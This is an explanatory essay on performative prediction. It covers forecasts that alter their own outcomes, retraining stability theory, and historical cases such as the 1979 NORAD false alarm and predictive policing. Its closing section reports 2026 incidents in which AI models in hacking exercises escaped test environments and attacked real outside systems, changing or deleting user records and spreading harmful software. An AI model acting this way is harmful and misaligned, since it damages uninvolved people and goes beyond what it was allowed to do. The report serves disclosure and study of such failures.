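Suppose a candidate would win 70 percent of the vote if no forecast were published, but some supporters stay home when victory looks safe, so that a published forecast of $\hat y$ leads to a result of $R(\hat y) = 0.7 - 0.4\hat y$. A forecast of 70 percent then leads to a result of 42 percent, while a forecast of 50 percent turns out to be correct.

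The pollster has to know $R$ to find that number. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If half of the voters who would have reacted ignore the poll, the correct forecast is about 58 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent leads to a result of 60 percent.

The argument also allows for several correct forecasts, with no basis for choosing between them. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. When nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, a forecast that people fully believe can come true whatever the facts were beforehand. If depositors believed a forecast that a sound bank was about to fail, their run on the bank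 could cause the failure, so the forecast's success would be poor evidence for the theory behind it.

Continuity can fail too. Suppose a water company bans garden hoses whenever the published probability of a shortage is 50 percent or more, and the ban always prevents a shortage that would otherwise occur. No single forecast is right, because every forecast below 50 percent leads to a shortage and every other forecast prevents one. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a similar difficulty in a model of a market economy. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

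Perdomo showed in 2025 that forecasters don't need continuity if they choose their forecasts partly at random. The water company could publish 49 percent half the time and 50 percent the other half. Shortages would then occur half the time, close to the average forecast of 49.5 percent. Perdomo's method finds such forecasts from observed outcomes, without knowing $R$ in advance. However, the guarantee covers only a chosen collection of statistical tests. Anyone who looked at the two forecasts separately would find that a shortage always followed "49 percent" and never followed "50 percent".

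### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where a model makes separate predictions for many people. In one of its examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant its model rates as likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

They describe such effects with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}$. If the bank deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, then $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data $z$ that it sees afterwards. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

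$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

If the bank retrains a stable model on the latest data, it gets the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the new data contradicts the model, even though a different model might do better once deployed. Similarly, the delivery robot never drove route B, so it collected no data there that could show whether that route was better.

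Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under conditions on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond: if two models differ by a distance of 1, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point moves by 1. The strong convexity $\alpha$ is a minimum curvature, so the gradient grows by at least $\alpha$ for each unit of distance from the best model. If

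$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

then retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$.

For the proof, let $G(\theta)$ be the model that results from retraining on the data from $\theta$, and compare two deployed models $\theta$ and $\varphi$. At $G(\varphi)$, the average gradient on the data from $\varphi$ is zero, because $G(\varphi)$ is the best fit to those data. (A best fit at the edge of the permitted range needs a slightly different argument.) Now replace these data with the data from $\theta$. The data move by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta - \varphi\|$, so the average gradient at $G(\varphi)$ becomes at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta - \varphi\|$. But on the new data the best fit is $G(\theta)$, so by strong convexity the gradient at $G(\varphi)$ is at least $\alpha$ times the distance between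 $G(\varphi)$ and $G(\theta)$. Together,

$$\alpha\,\|G(\theta) - G(\varphi)\| \le \beta\varepsilon\,\|\theta - \varphi\|$$

Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together when $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$ is below 1. A standard theorem then implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged, and setting $\varphi$ to that model gives the rate of convergence.

Take a video site that predicts how many thousand views a video will get and promotes it accordingly. If the site predicts $\theta$, views average $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared error, $(y - \theta)^2$, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The best fit is the average of the latest outcomes, so each round of retraining computes $\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\theta_t$. Starting from 0:

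| $\varepsilon$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| −1.2 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the predictions settle at 20. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they keep growing, because each increase in the prediction raises views by an even larger amount. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, high predictions reduce the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. The sensitivity is the absolute value of $\varepsilon$, so $-1.2$ also breaks the condition, and the predictions swing back and forth by growing amounts.

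Numbers of cars or views cannot fall below zero, so in practice the last sequence would alternate between 10 and 0 forever. The 1954 argument applies to this bounded version, and a prediction of about 4.5 would come true, but retraining never reaches it. Smaller corrections would work here. If the forecaster moves only 40 percent of the way to each retrained value, the predictions go from 0 to 4, 4.48 and 4.54. Smaller corrections would not help with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, because views always exceed the prediction and any correction raises it further.

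The other conditions matter as well. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss of $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$. Because this loss has no curvature in $\theta$, the best response to even a slightly positive outcome is the extreme value −1. Retraining then makes $\theta$ jump between −1 and 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is, unless $\theta$ starts at exactly zero.

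Above the threshold $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha = 1$, a stable model may be impossible to find in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a proof that computing one is PPAD-hard in this range, even if it exists. Computer scientists know no fast general method for PPAD-hard problems. Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by deploying a random mixture of models, which can be stable on average without any continuity condition.

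For example, the water company's mixture of 49 and 50 percent has an average squared error of about 0.255, while a fixed forecast of 50 percent, scored on the same outcomes, would get 0.25. Moving 49 closer to 50 shrinks the difference but never removes it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that approximately stable mixtures exist for convex losses, though exactly stable ones may not. For one non-convex loss, every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25.

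### Accuracy and steering

On the video site with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, suppose promotion also makes views harder to predict, so that their variance is $v + 2\theta$ for some constant $v$. The performative risk is the variance plus the squared difference between the average outcome and the prediction:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = v + 2\theta + (10 - 0.5\theta)^2$$

The stable prediction is still 20, because the best fit under squared error depends only on the average. Its risk is $v + 40$, but the lowest risk is $v + 36$, at a prediction of 16. Views then average 18, so the prediction is 2 too low, which adds 4 to the risk. But the lower prediction also reduces the variance by 8. Retraining would undo this gain by raising the prediction to 18, then 19, and so on toward 20.

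A predictor can reduce performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the data as they are, while steering means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. On the data that a prediction of 20 produces, predicting 16 does 16 points worse than predicting 20, so the whole advantage of predicting 16 comes from steering.

Steering can also favour overconfidence. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With their parameters set to $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75 percent for one kind of toss, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The model with the least squared error predicts 83 percent, but heads comes up 77 percent of the time. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*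 explains that a more extreme prediction makes the outcome more predictable, which, up to a point, reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Squared error rewards honest probabilities only when the prediction doesn't influence the outcome.

Whether steering is desirable depends on the outcome it leads to, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose a bank fails with exactly the probability that a forecaster publishes. Every forecast is then calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. A forecast of 50 percent has an average squared error of 0.25, the worst possible here. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent both have an error of zero, so minimising error does not favour the forecast that saves the bank. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves more generally that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated and stable and still have the highest performative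 risk of all.

Ranking models by their accuracy after deployment can favour one that does harm over one that helps. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes two hospital examples. In one, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment as a result, and the death makes the prediction look accurate. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, but the prediction looks wrong because extra care prevents the return.

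One remedy is to include the desired outcome in the loss. A school that wants more pupils to graduate, for example, could choose the model that is followed by the most graduations when deployed. Somebody then has to decide which outcomes are worth pursuing, and the model's output may no longer be a trustworthy probability. The same survey cites the philosopher Khosrowi, who objects to welcoming a prediction's influence on the outcome, because this can let values undermine the model's credibility, and also to simply cancelling that influence out, because this can give up real benefits.

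For medical decisions, a prediction of what would happen without the model may be more useful. A doctor could then read "40 percent without extra care" as a reason to act, even if the care later prevents the outcome. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers such a baseline predictor and notes that it does not minimise performative risk. The paper also points out that the standard framework cannot define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none, because it has no case in which nobody deploys one. Predicting zero views for a video, for example, does not represent that case, because it is still a prediction.

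Even a developer who wants the model with the lowest performative risk may struggle to find it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the risk can curve downwards, which puts its lowest point at an edge of the range of allowed models, even when the loss curves upwards and the sensitivity is below the threshold. A search that follows small improvements can then end at a model that isn't the best one. They also prove that if the loss changes by at most $L$ when a data point moves by 1, every optimal model lies within $2L\varepsilon/\alpha$ of every stable one. So when people respond weakly, ordinary retraining gets close to the optimum.

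### Policies that change their own environment

An agent's policy can change how its surroundings respond to its actions, as well as the data that it sees. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of self-driving cars that alter the behaviour of pedestrians and other drivers. They let both the transition dynamics and the rewards depend on the deployed policy, so that deploying $\pi$ produces the environment $\mathcal{M}(\pi)$. Using $J$ for expected discounted return as before, a stable policy $\pi_S$ and an optimal policy $\pi_P$ satisfy

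$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\mathcal{M}(\pi_S)}(\pi), \qquad \pi_P \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\mathcal{M}(\pi)}(\pi)$$

The stable policy is the best one for the environment it has created, whereas the optimal policy gets the most reward after the environment has responded to it.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ earns $0.5 - \varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $0.5 + \varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a policy that chooses $a$ a quarter of the time earns 0.45 from $a$ and 0.55 from $b$, or 0.525 on average. An engineer who retrains on these rewards will switch to always choosing $b$ and expect 0.55. Once the environment has responded, $b$ earns only 0.5. The new policy is stable, since both actions now earn the same, but it earns less than the old policy's 0.525.

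When the policy also changes the dynamics, it changes which states the agent can reach and how often. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They prove that repeated retraining converges if the rewards and dynamics respond smoothly to $d$ and each round also subtracts a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2$ from the return. For $S$ states and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for dynamics, the penalty weight has to satisfy

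$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

This requirement is very strong. With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, $\lambda$ has to be about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total return is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 5 million for any policy. Retraining would converge, but to a policy that reward barely influences. The condition is only sufficient, so convergence may well occur with a much smaller penalty. Mandal and colleagues studied how convergence depends on the penalty in a small grid world where one agent retrained and a second responded according to a smooth formula.

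Later work has relaxed parts of this setup. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) describes states and actions by a limited set of features instead of using a separate entry for every state, which allows larger problems. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for stopping at stable policies and aims for the optimal one.

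*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) examines how much is possible without assuming a smooth response to policy changes. That assumption is hard to verify and can fail when other agents react, because a small change in policy can make an opponent switch strategy completely. Mandal also uses random mixtures of policies, but finds that they help less in reinforcement learning than in prediction.

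A mixture is locally stable if no small change of policy would improve the return in the environments that the mixture produces. Mandal's algorithm achieves this for any response, even a discontinuous one, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Global stability requires that no alternative policy at all would do better in those environments. In one example in the paper, a mixture is exactly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of global stability by more than a fixed amount. The two can differ because the local test weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. A state they rarely reach has little weight, even if an alternative policy would visit it often and earn a high reward there.

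To get close to global stability, Mandal uses a parameter $\epsilon_P$ to limit how much the dynamics can vary between policies, though they may still jump within that range. The algorithm then has a gap of order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ that further training does not remove. Mandal also proves that no algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can in general reduce the gap below order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the two limits are 9 and 0.09, on a scale where the best possible return is 10. Some gap is therefore unavoidable, but the theory leaves its size very uncertain.

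### How well the theory fits real responses

The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues, describes this lack of memory as the difference between performative prediction and ordinary reinforcement learning. But real people remember earlier predictions, and voters who have seen several polls fail may stop reacting to polls, which changes $R$ and therefore the correct forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite extensions in which the response depends on earlier models or in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust.

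Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much the developer knows about the distribution map. A developer who knows it well enough to write a simulation can deploy thousands of models in it and choose the best before affecting anyone. The simulation then has a reality gap in how its people behave. If they react less strongly than real people, retraining that converges in the simulation may diverge in the world. On the video site, this would happen if the simulated $\varepsilon$ were 0.8 and the real one 1.2.

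Evidence about real responses is scarce. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they used a formula to determine how applicants changed their finances. The convexity condition is also unrealistic for neural networks, whose loss usually has many local minima as a function of the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this problem by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which makes sense because applicants react to the bank's decision and never see the weights.

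A developer may not know whether a model is affecting its data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* separates changes that a model causes from outside changes, such as an ageing population, and both can happen at once. Standard drift detectors show that the data have changed but cannot identify the cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose an experiment called CheckerBoard to identify it.

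On the video site, it would work roughly as follows. For the next 1,000 videos, the site labels every short video a hit and every long one a flop, whatever its normal model predicts. It then swaps the labels every 1,000 videos. If creators make more of whatever the site calls a hit, short videos become more common in one period and less common in the next. An outside trend towards short videos would not reverse with the labels. The program measures how the mix of videos changes between the start and end of each period. A statistical test then compares the changes under correct labels with those under incorrect ones, separately for actual hits and actual flops.

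Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on artificial data streams of 100,000 items, with 50 repetitions for each setting. It detected the effect more often when the periods were longer, because the response had more time to build up, and less often when the normal model handled a larger share of the items. When there was no effect, it still raised false alarms in 0 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the setting. They call this promising, but the test used a significance level of 1 percent for each of two classes, which should produce false alarms in only about 2 percent of runs. Some settings far exceeded that rate, so a single alarm is weak evidence of the effect.

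The experiment also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which may be acceptable for videos but would be hard to justify for loans or hospital patients. The method has not had a fully realistic test either. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no existing dataset in which anyone had detected such an effect, so for their most realistic trials they added artificial feedback to three datasets.

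## Simulated outcomes that caused real events

People have acted on simulated or calculated outcomes in missile warning, policing, public health and finance. These cases were not experiments, so it is often unclear how much of what followed was due to the simulation.

### The missile attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, processed missile warnings on computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD planned to test new warning software in November 1979 by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system. On 9 November, some of the simulated data reached the live warning display, and staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

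Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) contains an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff began the procedures for a mass attack, and the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that US nuclear forces did not raise their alert level.

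Officers found the error by checking data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the US Senate, describes how the warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to track the missiles. Both kinds of sensor were working normally on 9 November, and neither showed an attack. Some of their readings went directly to other command posts, where officers noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown says the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared.

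The officers also had practice questioning what their displays showed. In 1979 they held 78 lower-level conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and 1,544 routine conferences.

Press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

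After the incident, the military prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Test data still passed as real on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). In one case, a radar computer processed a simulated target as real. In the other, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, although everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test. No forces reacted to either. NORAD then moved testing to a separate copy of the warning system, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

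The messages that NORAD used to check its communication lines could be mistaken for warnings because they had the format of an attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning recurred, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the line checks to a format with no missile numbers, but false events had not stopped by 1985, according to GAO.

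Brown thought the 1979 incident showed that the safeguards worked. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because the same error could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect American alert measures and respond with their own, and a US official could not rule it out. American sensors might then have detected real Soviet preparations, which would have made the false warning more believable.

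### Patrols that follow their own records

Police departments often have no independent source of data like those satellites, because much of their crime data comes from their own patrols. Predictive policing programs use past records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) models what happens when the crimes those officers discover are added to the records.

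In the model, an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for district A and the other for district B. The program draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 60 percent of the time in A and 30 percent of the time in B, so that A has two-thirds of the crime. The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, and the city sends out 100 patrols per round. In the first round, 50 patrols in each district discover 30 crimes in A and 15 in B on average. The urn then holds 80 balls for A and 65 for B, so A gets 55 percent of the next patrols. If every round has the average result, A's share of patrols develops as follows:

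| Rounds completed | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 66% |

Without the correction, District A's share passes the true figure of 67 percent at about the fifth round and continues towards 100 percent. The district gains records both because it has more crime and because it has more patrols, and the program treats every record as evidence of crime.

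If the districts have equal crime rates but A starts with 60 percent of the records, its expected share stays at 60 percent, so the new data never correct the original imbalance. Chance can also create an imbalance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and crime rates are equal, A's long-run share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100 percent.

The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes, and to discard more of them where patrols go more often. If A receives a share $p$ of the patrols, the program keeps each crime from A with probability $1-p$ and each crime from B with probability $p$. With discovery rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the expected number of balls added per patrol is

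$$p\,\lambda_A(1-p) \text{ for A}, \qquad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p \text{ for B}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for both, so the additions depend only on the discovery rates, and A's share approaches 67 percent. The correction changes only the program's input, so a police department could use it without access to the program's code.

Reports from residents also help, but Ensign and Friedler find that these reports cannot remove the feedback entirely. If residents in the example also report 20 crimes in A and 10 in B every round, wherever the patrols go, A's share without the correction levels off at about 82 percent, which is still too high.

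The corrected model can still be wrong if patrols record crime differently in the two districts. If officers in A stop more people and so find more minor offences, the program will learn how often they record crime rather than how often it occurs.

Evidence of bias in predictive policing is mixed. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in mostly Black and low-income areas, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. This was a simulation, so no patrols followed the algorithm's output. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomized trial in Los Angeles that compared patrol maps made by an algorithm with maps made by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the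 people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company that sold the algorithm. The trial could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared, or one that took years to build up.

Los Angeles used the algorithm for burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves, so the feedback should be weaker there than for drug offences. But victims report crime more often in some districts than in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) showed in a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá that patrols can be sent to the wrong districts because of these differences, even when the program uses only victims' reports.

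### The epidemic that governments acted to prevent

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published projections for COVID-19 from a simulation of people in households, schools and workplaces. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour. They assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die.

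A much simpler epidemic model shows why the projection was so high. If each case initially leads to $R_0$ others and people mix at random, the share $z$ of the population that eventually becomes infected satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

For $R_0 = 2.4$ this gives 88 percent. The Imperial simulation, which had more realistic contacts, gave 81 percent.

The British government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day the report came out, and a week later ordered them to stay at home. Other scientific advice and news from Italian hospitals also gave the government reason to impose restrictions, so the effect of this report is uncertain. By the end of August, the United Kingdom had recorded about 41,500 deaths within 28 days of a positive test.

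Critics took the difference between 510,000 and 41,500 as proof that the model was wrong, but it has two possible sources. Let $D_0$ be the deaths that would have occurred without any response, $\hat D_0$ the projection of that number, and $D_1$ the deaths that did occur. Then

$$D_1 - \hat D_0 = (D_1 - D_0) + (D_0 - \hat D_0)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the response and the second is the projection's error. If $D_0$ was 510,000, the projection was correct and the response prevented 468,500 deaths over that period. If $D_0$ was 210,000, the projection was 300,000 too high and the response prevented 168,500 deaths. The recorded deaths are the same in both cases, so nobody can use them to judge the projection's accuracy.

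Data from a country with few legal restrictions would not give $D_0$ either, because people who hear about rising deaths avoid contact without being told to. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called it unlikely that people's behavior would stay the same.

A conditional projection can be tested when actual conditions turn out close to the ones it assumed. In April 2020, Gardner and colleagues projected tens of thousands of deaths in Sweden by the summer under measures close to those already in place. Sweden kept its measures fairly light and had recorded about 5,400 deaths by the start of July. The projection clearly failed, although part of the error may have come from the researchers' assumptions about how people would behave rather than from their model of the disease.

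From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub regularly had several teams project cases and deaths for the same scenarios, such as high or low vaccination. Howerton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the projections for periods when the scenarios' assumptions were close to reality. The scenarios stayed close for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant invalidated them. During those periods, the teams' combined projection was more reliable than any single model.

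Researchers can also rerun an old model with the measures a country actually adopted. Rice and colleagues (2020) did this with the Imperial model and found that it would have forecast British deaths well with an $R_0$ of about 3.5. This supports the model's structure but not its original $R_0$ of 2.4. It is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the researchers already knew the outcome when they found the $R_0$ that fit.

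Later models relied on data from an epidemic that governments were already trying to control. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to deaths in 11 European countries and attributed most of the fall in transmission to lockdowns. Many countries had introduced several measures within days of one another, while people were changing their behaviour voluntarily. Critics argued that the data could not separate these effects. The robot arm's logs had the same problem, because its controller always responded to a given position in the same way.

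### Option prices before and after 1987

An option is a contract that lets its owner buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. An option to buy is a call and an option to sell is a put. In 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. For a call on a share that pays no dividend, it is

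$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here $S$ is the share price, $K$ the strike price, $T$ the time in years until the option expires, and $r$ the interest rate. The volatility $\sigma$ measures how much the share price fluctuates, and $N(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The formula assumes that prices move without jumps and that trading is free, so a trader can offset the option's risk completely by continually adjusting a holding of shares.

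Everything except $\sigma$ is known, so traders can work backwards from an option's market price to the $\sigma$ that produces it, called the implied volatility. If the model is right, options on the same share with the same end date have the same implied volatility at every strike price.

In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), written with Yuval Millo, and *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that traders' use of the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula helped to make it accurate. Early market prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Fischer Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor. They bought options priced below the sheet's values and sold options priced above them, which pushed market prices towards the calculated values. By 1986, the implied volatility of options on the S&P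 500, an index of large American companies, hardly varied with the strike price, as the formula predicts.

On 19 October 1987, the index fell by about 20 percent. At a volatility of 20 percent a year, typical daily moves are about 1.3 percent, so the model makes such a fall practically impossible. Afterwards, puts with strike prices well below the market became expensive compared with the formula, and have generally stayed so. For example, at the 20 percent volatility used for other options, and ignoring interest, the formula gives a price of 0.20 for a three-month put with a strike price of 85 on a share that costs 100. If buyers who fear another crash pay 0.98, the implied volatility is 30 percent.

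Use of the theory may also have contributed to the crash. Many large investors had bought portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, based on the same mathematics. When many funds sold at once, prices moved in sudden jumps and trading became difficult, which violated the model's assumptions. MacKenzie uses the term counterperformativity for cases in which using a model makes it less accurate. He is cautious about the cause of the crash, and markets also fell in countries with little portfolio insurance.

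Critics doubt that the formula caused the earlier fit. The new exchange also brought more trading, lower costs and stronger competition, which can remove mispricing whatever method traders use. Haug and Taleb (2011) argue that traders relied on older rules of thumb and never needed the formula. Moore and Juh (2006) found that investors in Johannesburg already priced similar contracts sensibly about 60 years before the formula appeared.

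Mixon (2009) compared option prices from the nineteenth century with modern ones. The older prices had higher implied volatilities at low strike prices, as prices have had since the 1987 crash. The exchange and modern pricing models arrived together and brought market prices much closer to calculated ones, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. Mixon's result is compatible with MacKenzie's claim about the years up to 1986, but it suggests that the crash may have restored an old pattern.

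From 1994, Bruno Dupire, Mark Rubinstein and others developed models that let volatility vary with the share price and the date, and fitted them to the market prices of options after the crash. Such models reproduce current option prices by design, so matching those prices is no longer a test of the model.

### Confirmation, defeat and outside data

Acting on a prediction can confirm or defeat it, as in the earlier hospital examples, but the four cases here do not all fit one of these types:

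| Case | What acting on the outcome did to it | Data the loop had not touched |
|---|---|---|
| Missile warning, 1979 | Neither confirmed nor prevented it, since no attack was coming | Satellite and radar readings, within a minute |
| Predictive policing | Confirms it in the urn model; field evidence is mixed | Surveys of residents, mostly used by researchers |
| COVID-19 projection, 2020 | Defeated it, by an unknown amount | None for a whole epidemic without any response |
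| Option pricing | Perhaps confirmed it until 1987, then perhaps helped to defeat it | Prices from before 1973, which historians recovered later |

Only the missile warning system had independent data that people could check before acting irreversibly. A police department could get such data by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places, for the same reason that an engineer adds random variation to a robot's commands. No government could responsibly leave part of its population unprotected to test an epidemic model, so modellers have to test the model's components separately. For instance, they can estimate the share of infected people who die by comparing deaths with antibody surveys, even in a country that locked down.

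## Agents that treat real systems as part of a simulation

In 2026, language models mistakenly treated real computer systems as parts of a simulation. This was the reverse of the 1979 NORAD incident, in which officers had to work out that an apparent attack was only test data. The models made the mistake during capture-the-flag exercises, which AI companies use to measure how well a model can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from a target machine. It works without human help, alternating between written reasoning and commands.

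Anthropic began searching its past exercises in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. It missed some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes all four. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

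### What the four incidents affected

In each exercise, the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left it connected. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

| Model | What it affected | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
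|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | An outside party's system, including one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's user records, some of which it changed or deleted | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that ran its harmful software, and a security company's database | Simulated | Time ran out |
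| Internal research model | One company's systems | Simulated, then real | It stopped by itself |

Mythos 5 had published the software in a public code library, which removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

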